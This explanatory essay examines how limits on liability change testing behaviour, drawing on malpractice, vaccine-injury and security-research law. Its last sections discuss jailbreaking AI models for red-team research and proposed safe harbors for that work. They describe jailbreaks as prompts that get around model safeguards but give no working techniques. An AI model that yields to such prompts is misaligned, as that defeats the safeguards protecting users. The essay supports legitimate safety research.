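About 6.5 million people a year go to American emergency departments with chest pain, according to *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*. Some of them are having a heart attack or are close to one. Sending such a patient home is one of the most common reasons emergency doctors are sued, and the average payout of $2.3 million is the highest for any emergency complaint. An insurer or the patient usually pays for an extra test, so it costs the doctor little, and a normal result is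 useful evidence if the patient sues. Ordering tests mainly to protect against lawsuits is a form of defensive medicine, which also includes avoiding care for the same reason.

The other kinds of claim do little to discourage tests. A patient who gets a false alarm about heart disease has usually lost too little to interest a lawyer. Claims over injuries from the test itself are also rare for the simpler tests. The American College of Cardiology's *Medical Professional Liability Claims Associated With Stress Testing* (2024) describes 524 closed claims against cardiologists insured by one large company. Only 14 concerned noninvasive stress tests, and half of those were over treadmill injuries. The 14 claims amount to about one for every 1,800 years of a cardiologist's work.

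In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, 72 percent of respondents said they ordered imaging solely to protect themselves, and 67 percent said the same of laboratory tests. Doctors who resent lawsuits may exaggerate, and few people know exactly why they ordered a scan. But the paper also reports that defensive imaging for back pain has become routine at the first examination. Courts generally judge a doctor by what other doctors do, so a test that doctors first order as a precaution can become a legal requirement.

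A doctor who has accepted a patient can be liable for leaving out a test, but an independent laboratory that declines to test a fire extinguisher is generally not liable to the people who later use it. The threat of lawsuits can therefore lead doctors to test more and laboratories to test less, and a shield could have the opposite effect on each. A surgeon who refuses risky operations or moves to a state with fewer lawsuits is a closer medical parallel to a laboratory that turns down work.

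### Military patients who could not sue

In 1950 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* that members of the armed forces could not sue the government for injuries connected with their service. As a result, active-duty patients could not sue their military doctors for malpractice. Sergeant Carmelo Rodriguez died in 2007 at 29 after military doctors, by his family's account, failed to act on a skin cancer. Unlike a civilian's family, his family could not sue. Congress later let service members bring malpractice claims to the Defense Department, though they still cannot take those claims to court.

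Active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but service members' families and military retirees can, and any patient can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate the effects of immunity. They compared active-duty patients in military hospitals with active-duty patients in civilian hospitals. Because the two kinds of hospital might also differ for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, they then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in both.

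One version of the analysis covered only urgent conditions, for which patients had less chance to choose when and where to seek treatment. Patients who could always sue received treatment that was about 3 percent less intensive in military hospitals than in civilian ones, while the difference for active-duty patients was almost 7 percent. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives an effect of immunity of a little over 3 percent. Frakes and Gruber estimated effects of roughly 2 to 4 percent in the other versions limited to urgent conditions.

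Healthier patients might still prefer one kind of hospital. The researchers therefore also used the closure of 15 military hospitals, which pushed nearby patients toward civilian care whether or not they wanted it. A closure reduced a local patient's chance of receiving military hospital care by about 23 percent. In an analysis based only on these closures, immunity made treatment roughly 5 to 7 percent less intensive.

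NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) gives a main estimate that spending on hospital patients was 5 percent lower when they could not sue. These patients also had 22 percent less diagnostic testing. The tests counted were mostly scans and examinations with a camera inside the body, and they excluded tests during childbirth.

The researchers found no evidence that immunity harmed patients, but did not consider this conclusive. About 1 in 200 patients died within 90 days of admission, 4 percent returned to the hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and 1.5 percent suffered an event such as a preventable complication. The researchers counted deaths for up to a year, long enough to detect many missed heart attacks but not a missed cancer that takes several years to kill. Rodriguez's family complained of an error whose harm appears slowly, as with such a cancer.

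These hospitals also had unusual patients and doctors. Active-duty patients are healthier than the general population, and military doctors are more likely to be on salary. Doctors who earn a fee for each test have another reason to keep ordering tests when they no longer face the threat of a suit. Money may not have been the military doctors' main worry about lawsuits, because families who sue over treatment in military hospitals sue the government, not the doctor. Much of the effect may therefore come from doctors wanting to avoid the stress, lost time and damage to their reputation that a lawsuit brings.

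### Damage caps and the choice of heart test

Damage caps are a weaker shield than military immunity. In a 2018 paper in *JAMA Cardiology*, Farmer and colleagues studied how caps affect heart testing. Their sample of 75,801 doctors compared those in nine states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with those in 20 states without caps. They used 1999 to 2013 records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people.

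A doctor who suspects heart disease can begin with a stress test, which shows how the heart performs when it works harder. Angiography is more invasive: a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries and injects dye to show blockages on an X-ray. It gives a clearer answer but carries more risk.

| Decision | Change in cap states relative to states without caps | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
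| Any test for suspected coronary disease | −0.05% | −8.0% to 7.9% |
| Angiography as the first test | −24% | −40% to −7% |
| Stress test as the first test | 7.8% | −3.6% to 19.3% |
| Angiography after a stress test | −21% | −40% to −2% |
| Procedure to restore blood flow after testing | −23% | −40% to −4% |

Doctors in the cap states ordered heart tests about as often as before, but they used angiography as the first test less often and were slower to order it after a stress test. George Washington University's *Evidence That Legal Reforms Which Reduce Malpractice Risk Decrease Defensive Medicine* quotes the researchers' conclusion that doctors who face less malpractice risk will "tolerate greater clinical uncertainty". The researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals are wide.

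That tolerance is good for patients if angiography would have told the doctor nothing useful, but bad for them if it would have found a dangerous blockage. The test rates don't show which happened more often. *The impact of tort reform on intensity of treatment* examined a separate set of heart patients and offers some reassurance. Treatment became less intensive overall after malpractice reforms, and deaths from coronary heart disease did not rise.

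Courtemanche and Garuccio's review found no clear overall effect of caps on diagnostic testing, which makes it harder to predict how a shield will affect the amount of testing. One study they reviewed found that caps reduced X-ray orders at office visits, while another found that caps increased Medicare spending on imaging and laboratory work. Doctors who accept more uncertainty may sometimes choose a cheaper scan over an invasive procedure, which would increase the number of scans.

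For emergency care, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina went further than capping damages and required patients to prove gross negligence. One study in the review found no evidence that this changed the use of diagnostic tests, although charges per visit fell in Georgia. Unlike military immunity, the gross-negligence rule still let patients sue and argue about how bad the mistake was. That could explain why the results differed, as could the unusual pay and patients of military hospitals. More than 70 percent of malpractice suits against American doctors end without any payment to the patient. If doctors mostly dread the suit itself, a shield that applies only at the end of one may do little to change their behavior.

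Caps had a clearer effect on where doctors were willing to work. Several studies in the review found that states gained doctors after adopting a cap, although others found no change. One study found an increase only in rural areas, which often struggle to attract doctors, and another only in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. British audit firms similarly moved toward riskier clients after they gained limited liability. However, the doctors a state gains may come from other states, so these results do not show how many people a shield would bring into the profession.

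### Whether patients suffered more harm

Fewer tests might reflect less waste or less care, so researchers have also looked directly at patients' injuries. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that after states capped noneconomic damages, hospitals had more adverse events that good care can often prevent, such as infections and surgical injuries. According to an earlier abstract reproduced by Public Citizen, the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. The increase was in nonfatal harm, and the researchers found no significant change in deaths after hospital treatment.

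Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that caps had almost no effect on several other measures of care. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and a health survey from 1987 to 2008. They counted a hospitalization as avoidable if good care outside the hospital should have prevented it, such as an admission for uncontrolled diabetes.

| Measure | Estimated change after a cap | Largest worsening within the 95% confidence interval |
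|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions, such as heart attack and stroke | 0.8% increase | 6.6% increase |
| Avoidable hospitalizations | 0.3% increase | 4.9% increase |
| Serious tearing during childbirth | 2.2% decrease | 5.7% increase |
| Preventable complications of childbirth | 1.2% decrease | 6.9% increase |
| Women receiving recommended mammograms | Close to zero | 2.1% decrease |

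The results rule out a large decline in the measures studied, but the right-hand column is consistent with modest harm. If a cap raised hospital deaths from these conditions by 5 percent, this study might not have detected it, although an increase of that size would matter a great deal to patients.

Both studies could be right. Zabinski and Black counted many kinds of hospital injury, including injuries in surgery. Frakes and Jena avoided surgical injuries because a cap might change which patients have surgery. They concentrated on childbirth, deaths and care outside hospitals. A cap might make surgical teams less careful without changing how family doctors manage diabetes. The caps also differed in size, and Frakes and Jena's longer period included several waves of reform. They cautioned against relying on an early version of Zabinski and Black's work because it covered only Texas. The later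 comparison of five states partly answers that objection.

Insurance may explain why many studies find small effects. Frakes and Jena note in a later version of *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (2015) that doctors' insurance premiums typically do not depend on their own claims records. A cap therefore does not directly save a fully insured doctor money. It can still affect that doctor if it makes lawyers less willing to take cases, but studies disagree about whether caps reduce the number of suits.

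The legal standard may matter more than the size of the award. Frakes and Jena compare a damage cap to a smaller speeding fine, and a change in the standard of care to a new speed limit. Some states once judged doctors by the customs of their own area. About 16 switched to a national standard during the years studied, which required more of doctors where care had been poor and less where it had been good. Quality rose substantially in the first group and did not fall in the second. Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, since poor results often move toward the average, but if that were the whole explanation, quality should also have fallen in the states with the best results.

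This suggests that a shield's effect on testers' care depends on what else the law requires of them. A liability cap combined with a demanding standard might produce better work than unlimited liability under a standard that each profession sets for itself. But the evidence comes from doctors, who learn the national standard from textbooks, training and colleagues, and a new field of testing may have no such standard.

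### Why two limits on liability can have opposite effects

The economists Currie and MacLeod examined American births from 1989 to 2001 in *First Do No Harm?* (2008). They found that caps on noneconomic damages led to more cesarean sections and more preventable complications, while reform of the joint and several liability rule reduced complications. The effects differed even though both reforms limit what some defendants pay.

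Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full award from any defendant who is partly at fault. If a jury awards $1 million and finds a doctor 60 percent responsible and a hospital 40 percent, the patient can collect from the hospital whatever the doctor's insurance doesn't pay. After the reform, the hospital owes only $400,000, and the patient has to pursue the doctor for the other $600,000. Currie and MacLeod argue that this gives doctors a stronger reason to be careful, because they can no longer rely on the hospital to pay for their mistakes. A cap, by contrast, reduces what the doctor owes without tying anyone else's share more closely to their own conduct.

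Many people think doctors perform cesarean sections to avoid being sued, so the increase in them needs another explanation. A cesarean is quicker to schedule than a natural birth and may pay better, but it can injure the mother, and a doctor who performs one without good reason can be sued for that injury. If doctors already perform too many, liability restrains them, and a cap weakens that restraint. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that a later study by Frakes and Gruber found more cesarean sections among military patients who could not sue. The same immunity therefore appears to have reduced diagnostic tests but increased cesarean sections.

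Immunity from test-damage claims might likewise lead an independent tester to use more intrusive tests.

The wider evidence on childbirth is more mixed than this explanation suggests. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten results in which malpractice reforms reduced intensive procedures, ten in which they increased them, and 30 with no clear effect. Reform of joint and several liability has the most consistent record on quality, with six results showing better outcomes, three showing no change and none showing worse ones. Their count treats each result equally, however precise it was, and several results come from the same study.

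### Radiologists reading mammograms

Radiologists who read screening mammograms have a job much closer to an independent tester's. Another doctor or a screening program sends them X-rays of women who mostly have no symptoms. The radiologists look for signs of cancer, report what they see and usually leave treatment to someone else. They can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman for more tests. Missed cancers are a frequent cause of malpractice suits, while a healthy woman who is recalled has less reason to sue. By the reasoning in the earlier example about passing and failing products, a radiologist who fears lawsuits should recall more women.

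Elmore and colleagues tested this prediction in *Radiology* in 2005. They surveyed radiologists in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire and matched the answers of 124 of them to the more than 550,000 mammograms they had read from 1996 to 2001. About half had faced a malpractice claim of some kind. Three-quarters worried about the effect of malpractice suits on mammography, and more than half said this worry led them to recommend more biopsies. Yet neither past claims nor current worry was significantly associated with how often radiologists recalled patients.

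Radiologists may overestimate how much lawsuits influence them. Alternatively, nearly all of them may have been worried enough to recall more women, which would leave little difference between the most and least anxious. Elmore and colleagues raised the second explanation because American radiologists recall more patients than radiologists in other countries do. Their study could not test it, since every radiologist in the sample worked under American malpractice law. The study also compared different radiologists at one time. Some may recall many patients by temperament and avoid lawsuits as a result, which could hide an effect of fear.

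About a third of the radiologists surveyed had considered giving up mammograms because of malpractice concerns. Fear of liability may therefore first affect whether testers keep testing at all. But many who consider quitting may never do so, and the survey covered only radiologists who were still reading mammograms, so it missed any who had already stopped.

### The 1986 vaccine law

The Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* describes how lawsuits affected the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Parents blamed the vaccine for seizures and brain damage in their children. They filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

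Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which shielded manufacturers from some lawsuits and created a fund for injured people that opened in 1988. Someone who believes a covered vaccine caused an injury must first bring a claim to the fund, before a special group of federal judges often called the vaccine court. A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the law blocks claims over unavoidable side effects if the company made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings.

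The shield proved stronger than some lawyers had expected. Hannah Bruesewitz's parents believed that a vaccine had caused her seizures in 1992, when she was a baby. After the vaccine court rejected their claim, they sued the company responsible for the vaccine, arguing that it should have sold a safer design. The Supreme Court ruled that the Act bars all such claims, though a manufacturer can still be liable for a badly made dose or an inadequate warning.

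A company that can't be sued over an outdated design has less reason to run trials on a replacement. But a company that expects ruinous lawsuits may decide not to develop vaccines at all. The law could therefore have raised or lowered the number of trials.

### New trials after vaccines became more profitable

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied how vaccine trials changed after three American policies made certain vaccines more profitable. The policies were the 1986 Act, a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. She compared diseases affected by these policies with diseases that none of them affected. After the policies, the number of new clinical trials of vaccines for the affected diseases rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

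That increase is an average over three policies, two of which raised profits by giving manufacturers more customers, so it should not all be credited to liability protection. A shield's effect could have been smaller or larger than the average. Besides limiting suits, the 1986 Act paid injured families and may have reassured parents about vaccinating their children.

The result for whooping cough, one of the diseases the Act covered, is harder to interpret because Japan had introduced a vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, and companies elsewhere already had a reason to test their own versions. The earlier lawsuits may have strengthened that reason, since a vaccine with fewer side effects would lead to fewer lawsuits. Comparing whooping cough with other diseases cannot fully remove an influence that affected only whooping cough.

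Finkelstein did not find a similar increase in earlier-stage research. Companies may have moved promising vaccines they already had into trials, which would take less time and money than starting new projects. If testers respond the same way, a shield would have its quickest effect on people who already have the skills and tools to test but are holding back.

The companies in Finkelstein's study were also testing their own products and could earn large profits from a success. An independent tester normally earns only a fee, however well the product sells. Finkelstein estimated that manufacturers spent an extra 6 cents a year on research for each additional dollar of expected yearly revenue. That figure cannot be applied to a laboratory or evaluation group funded by fees or donations.

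### What a compensation fund adds

A liability shield without a compensation fund moves the cost of an accident from the company to the injured person. With the vaccine fund, everyone who buys the vaccine shares most of that cost. The government taxes each dose 75 cents for every disease it prevents, so a dose of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25. The fund uses this money to pay medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

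Claimants do not have to show that anyone was careless. A government table lists injuries for each vaccine, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours, and the court presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it began within the stated time. Someone with an unlisted injury must prove that the vaccine caused it, which is often difficult. The fund also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for losing claims, if the claimant acted in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim. It paid the Bruesewitz family's lawyers although the family lost.

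The fund has less effect on care. Because the tax is the same for every maker of a given vaccine, a careless company pays no more per dose than a careful one. The tax raises the price of vaccination to reflect injuries, but it does not reward better design or testing. The incentive for those comes mainly from the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a vaccine before companies can sell it, and from the few kinds of lawsuit that the Act still allows. Charging each company according to its own record of injuries would restore part of the incentive to be careful, but it would also bring back some of the uncertainty that led companies to leave the market, especially if a single product caused many injuries.

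Paying for testers' mistakes through a fund would be harder than paying for vaccine injuries. The vaccine table works because doctors know which injuries a vaccine can cause and how soon they appear. Hazards that a tester misses can cause almost any kind of harm, long after the test, and the product's maker usually shares the blame. If a fund required proof that a better test would have prevented the harm, injured people would have to prove much of what they must now prove in court. If it paid for every injury from a tested product, it would insure the maker as well as the tester, and the maker would have less reason to fix the problems that tests found.

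## Safe harbors for security researchers and independent AI researchers

Many security researchers test other people's products uninvited, unlike doctors, whose patients come to them, and vaccine makers, who test their own products. These researchers buy a device or open an account, look for flaws that criminals could use, and report what they find to the company or the public. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, write that these outsiders find the vast majority of critical software flaws.

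Researchers who test a company's product uninvited have promised nobody a thorough search, so they are unlikely to be sued for missing a hazard. The main danger comes from the company, which may sue them, call the police or close their accounts. It has little reason to do so if they find nothing, so the risk falls mostly on researchers who find flaws and gives them a reason to keep quiet.

### The laws that apply to uninvited tests

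Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera to find out whether strangers could watch through it. She breaks the encryption on the camera's software to read it. She then sends unusual requests to the company's server and finds that it will show her another customer's video.

What she did on the server may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. *DOJ Announces It Will Not Charge CFAA Violations for Good-Faith Security Research* (2022) quotes its central provision, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The penalty is a fine or prison, and the company can also sue. The Federal Docket's *DOJ releases updated charging policy* (2022) explains that the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people who have permission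 to see data do not violate the Act by using that permission for an improper purpose. The ruling would not help the researcher, who had no permission to see the other customer's video.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, bars people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who breaks its encryption may violate section 1201 even if she never distributes a copy. The copyright holder can sue for damages and ask a court to stop her. A willful violation for commercial or private financial gain can also be a crime. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues recall that in 2000, threats under this law forced a group of Princeton researchers to withdraw a paper already accepted for publication.

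The camera's license may also forbid customers to take its software apart, in which case the company can sue her for breach of contract. If she publishes her findings, the company might add claims for libel or misuse of trade secrets.

### Copyright exemptions for security research

The Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from section 1201's ban on circumvention. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures* describes the procedure. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, examines whether the ban is hurting people who want to use a type of work without infringing copyright. The Register then recommends exemptions to the Librarian, and those granted last three years.

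Security researchers won such an exemption. In 2021 the Register recommended defining good-faith security research by three conditions: the researcher must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harming anyone, and use the results mainly to make such devices or services safer. In 2024 the Register recommended renewing every earlier exemption that someone had sought to renew, according to Finnegan's *Final Rule Issued In The U.S. Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* (2024). The next round is due in 2027.

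An exemption lifts only the ban on breaking technical protections. It would help the researcher if she broke the camera's encryption, but the company could still sue her under the CFAA for accessing the server and under contract law for violating the license.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors for the first time not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, uses the Register of Copyrights' 2021 definition of such research. A prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did good-faith research and intended to do so. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from a product's owner does not qualify.

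The policy also prevents prosecutors from treating a breach of a public website's terms of service as hacking. The department will not charge someone under the CFAA for using a false name on a social network that forbids it, even though doing so breaks a contract. It may charge a user who gets into someone else's account, so the researcher who saw another customer's video would have to rely on the good-faith provision.

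A company can weaken a researcher's legal position by sending her a clear written order to stop. Once she has received and understood it, the Justice Department treats any further access as unauthorized. Prosecutors are still instructed to decline cases involving good-faith research, but she can no longer argue that she had permission.

The manual states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If a prosecutor ignored the policy, the researcher could not get the charge dismissed on that ground. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so it does not prevent state charges or a suit by the camera company.

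Lisa Monaco, then the Deputy Attorney General, said when the Department of Justice announced the policy that the department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". If she was right, the policy has probably prevented few prosecutions, and its benefit would come mainly from reassuring researchers who feared prosecution.

### What a company can promise

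Companies can remove some of the remaining risk by giving up their own legal claims against researchers. Many publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets rules for outsiders who find and report flaws, and some promise not to sue anyone who follows it. GitHub, which hosts software projects, promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify law enforcement, over "accidental or good faith violations" of its policy. IBM (2025) defines good faith much as the Register does but requires researchers to avoid harming IBM as well as the public. A company with such a rule might argue that publishing an embarrassing flaw harms it.

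A safe harbor promise gives a researcher little protection if the company can cancel it by declaring that the researcher acted in bad faith. HackerOne runs a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws and pay rewards for them. *Safe Harbor*, its guide to its standard promises, advises that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, the guide advises them to look to the best practices of security research.

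A company can waive only its own claims. The government decides whether to prosecute, even when the victim does not want a prosecution. The company's permission still helps against a hacking charge, because that offense requires unauthorized access and a company can authorize access to its own computers. But permission is no defense to crimes that do not require unauthorized access, such as creating certain illegal images.

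Injured third parties also keep their claims, because they never agreed to give them up. If the researcher's test crashes a computer that the camera company rents from another firm, that firm can still sue, and so can the family in the video. For the same reason, the refund limit on *Good Housekeeping*'s seal could not stop a shopper from suing over her injuries.

GitHub tries to reduce this risk by controlling what it tells third parties. Before it shares details of a report with an affected company, it notifies the researcher and obtains the company's commitment not to take legal action. It does not reveal the researcher's name without written permission. These steps help only if the company has not already discovered the test on its own.

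| Protection | Whom it restrains | Main conditions | Claims that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright exemption | Anyone enforcing section 1201 | Good-faith security research; renewal every three years | Hacking, contract and other claims |
| 2022 charging policy | Federal prosecutors | Good-faith security research | Civil suits and state charges |
| Company safe harbor | The company that made the promise | The company's rules on scope, harm and disclosure | Prosecution and claims by third parties |

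### Whether legal risk deters researchers

Software companies have questioned whether researchers need more protection. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the Copyright Office that supporters of a security exemption had shown very little evidence that the DMCA was stopping good-faith tests. Two surveys have since provided some evidence of this.

In 2016 the NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, a working group convened by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 researchers in 51 countries. Sixty percent cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92 percent usually reported flaws to the company or through a coordinating body, and 4 percent usually kept them to themselves. The group concluded that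 legal fear was not a barrier in itself but might change how researchers disclose flaws.

The question was about what researchers do after they find a flaw, so the answers are weak evidence of whether fear stops them from looking. The group recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected them to have more experience with disclosure than most researchers. Like the survey of radiologists who were still reading mammograms, this survey would have missed many people who had already given up the work.

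Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take a survey about abandoned research and received 110 usable responses. About half of the respondents had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter had dropped or changed a project because of that fear. On a separate question, 38 percent agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular target. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with four other reasons, on average, such as a lack of computing equipment or a product that was not popular enough.

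Some of these answers are hard to reconcile. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target. The low response rate is also a problem, because people who had received threats may have been more eager to take part.

The written comments describe how deterrence affected researchers. One "sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade", and another destroyed their notes. Others gave their findings to a journalist anonymously. A few published because a company had tried to scare them into silence.

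Twenty-four respondents had received legal threats, but only two had been defendants in court. Much of the deterrence seems to come well before any judgment, as it does for doctors who fear malpractice suits they would probably win. A protection that helps only at trial would therefore leave much of that deterrence in place. A legal threat is also greater relative to the reward for researchers than for paid testers, since only 15 percent of the researchers in the NTIA group's survey expected money for reporting a flaw.

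In *Under Pressure* (2026), a more recent survey of security researchers and journalists, 69 percent of respondents said they or their employers had faced threats of legal action or arrest. This suggests that legal threats remained common among such people after the Justice Department changed its policy. It does not show that threats have tripled since 2017, because the newer survey counted threats against employers and included journalists, most of whom cover criminal gangs.

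### Evidence from behavior

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested how companies respond to researchers' requests. Four researchers, two of them professors and two independent, wrote to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics, asking permission to examine a product and perhaps get around its security. The analysis left out companies that may never have received the request and those that would continue only by telephone. Of the remaining 53 companies, 15 gave permission, 5 refused, 10 replied without reaching a decision, and 23 never answered.

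Professors received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. Universities have lawyers to defend their staff, so the researchers best protected against a suit were also the most likely to get permission.

Permission usually came with conditions. Of the companies that agreed, 80% wanted advance warning of the findings, and four wanted editorial control over the published report. A researcher who accepts editorial control reduces the risk of a lawsuit but may be unable to warn the public.

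This experiment shows that many companies will not give up their legal claims when a researcher asks, but it does not show that they would sue. Recruiting researchers for it also produced a little evidence about deterrence. Three researchers agreed to send the letters and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies. Their fear was at least partly financial, since some of their projects received money from such companies.

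Neither survey tracked research before and after a safe harbor took effect. A company could compare the number of reports it received before and after, but the count might rise because the company had also begun to pay rewards or had publicized its reporting channel. A better study would compare companies that adopted a safe harbor with similar ones that adopted it later. It would count confirmed serious flaws, because an increase in trivial reports would show little benefit. HackerOne could do this study well because it hosts many companies' programs. It turns on its older safe harbor by default for new programs but makes its newer one for AI optional.

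The same comparison could show whether protected researchers are less careful, if companies also recorded the outages and data exposures that tests caused. Deterrence surveys cannot show this. In the NTIA group's survey, more than a quarter of researchers had at some point published a flaw because a company missed a deadline for responding. Publishing can expose users to attack before a fix exists, but it can also force a slow company to act. The survey also did not separate researchers with a safe harbor from those without one.

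The conditions probably preserve some incentive for care, since a reckless researcher loses the protection. But the usual test is whether the researcher designed the work to avoid harm, so someone who planned carefully and then made a careless mistake might still qualify. GitHub's promise expressly covers accidents. The researcher remains liable to outsiders, so the promise weakens the incentive for care mainly where the company is the only likely victim.

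### Why AI researchers also fear losing their accounts

Researchers who study AI models look for many problems that are not security flaws, such as racist text, instructions for making a weapon or copies of an artist's work. To find them, they often use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading developers' terms prohibited this kind of testing. The terms were meant to stop criminals but made no clear exception for research.

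A security researcher can test a camera at home, but most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, so anyone who wants to test one needs an account. The developer can close that account without going to court, proving a breach or giving a reason. Even a researcher who would certainly win a lawsuit can lose access overnight, including access needed for unrelated work.

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the one case they describe in detail, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. In its terms, Midjourney also warned users who infringed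 copyright that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

These risks may affect what researchers study as well as how much. Longpre et al. report, based on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that some researchers choose milder topics, for example by testing text when images would be more likely to provoke a ban. Much of the research also concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and test on their own computers. Fear of suspension may be one reason for the interest in Llama, but researchers can also examine a downloaded model more deeply.

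This evidence is weaker than the security surveys. Longpre and colleagues did not count how many projects researchers dropped, and acknowledge that they heard only from people who chose to do safety research. As researchers in the field, they would also benefit from the protections they propose.

### The proposal for legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers voluntarily commit not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research, provided the researchers follow certain rules.

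| Party | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Developer, on legal action | Neither sue nor threaten to sue; treat the research as authorized under the CFAA; make no DMCA claim; waive terms that forbid the research; confirm the researcher's good faith if someone else takes legal action |
| Developer, on accounts | Make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, even if the findings hurt the company; offer independent review of requests for access; allow appeals; restore wrongly suspended accounts |
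| Researcher | Test only the systems the policy covers; report flaws promptly; keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days; avoid disrupting services or violating privacy; stop and delete all copies if private data appears |

The ban on threats matters because few of the threats in the 2017 survey led to a court case. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, so that a researcher could defend their conduct in court. Meta and Anthropic both had that discretion under their policies at the time.

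One objection to safe harbors is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court can examine afterward, so malicious users would remain liable. This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions. A developer that sees someone asking for help with a weapon has to decide immediately whether to suspend their account, and a later finding of bad faith may come too late to prevent harm.

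The proposal offers two ways to handle such cases. Universities, nonprofits or government bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approved. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want data on users of Meta's social networks. Alternatively, a developer could suspend an account and then let the researcher appeal through an open process, ideally with independent reviewers.

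Prior approval would give developers better information about who is testing their models, but it might shut out independent researchers, who were already much less successful than professors at getting companies' permission. Appeals would be open to everyone, but researchers would have no access while they waited.

The proposal does not protect researchers from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to make a model generate certain images, whatever the purpose. Developers cannot make exceptions to such laws, and Longpre and colleagues suggest that legislatures may need to write them.

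After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a summary of the proposal alongside an open letter supporting it, noted that the scope of this protection was unclear. Cohere allowed adversarial tests of its models but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI's change shows that researchers can persuade a developer to alter its rules, but it does not show that more people tested its models afterward.

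### Changes since the proposal

Researchers also asked the Copyright Office to exempt studies of AI "trustworthiness" from section 1201. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee supported an exemption for AI safety research, but the office refused the request in October 2024. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the Register, Shira Perlmutter, accepted that AI trustworthiness was important but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201. She also concluded that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

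If Perlmutter was right, an exemption would have done little for researchers whose main problem is losing their accounts. Her reasoning supports the case for a separate commitment to protect accounts, although the refusal denied researchers a legal protection. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

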